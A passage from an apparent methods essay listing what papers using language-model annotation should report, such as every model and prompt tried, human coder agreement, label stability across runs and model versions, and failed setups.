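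The justification for choosing a model and the comparison with other models didn't get enough votes, and are only optional. For annotation that is too lenient, since the choice of model can reverse a finding. A paper that relies on model labels should also give:

- every model, prompt and reasoning setting the researcher tried, with its score
- who the human coders were, how they trained, and their agreement with one another, as both raw agreement and alpha
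- how common each label is
- the chosen model's agreement on the held-back texts, with its margin of error, by category and subgroup
- the number of texts and labels per request, which Pipal and colleagues point out can affect results
- how often labels changed between runs and between models, which is on the checklist that Camuffo and colleagues propose
- for a long project, the scores on a fixed set of texts before and after any change of model version, also from Camuffo and colleagues' checklist

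Calderon and colleagues ask researchers who use the alternative annotator test to report the reason for the allowance as well as the winning rate. Researchers will probably most want to leave out the list of failed attempts, but without it a reader can't tell whether a score of 91% came from the only setup they tried or from the luckiest of 20.
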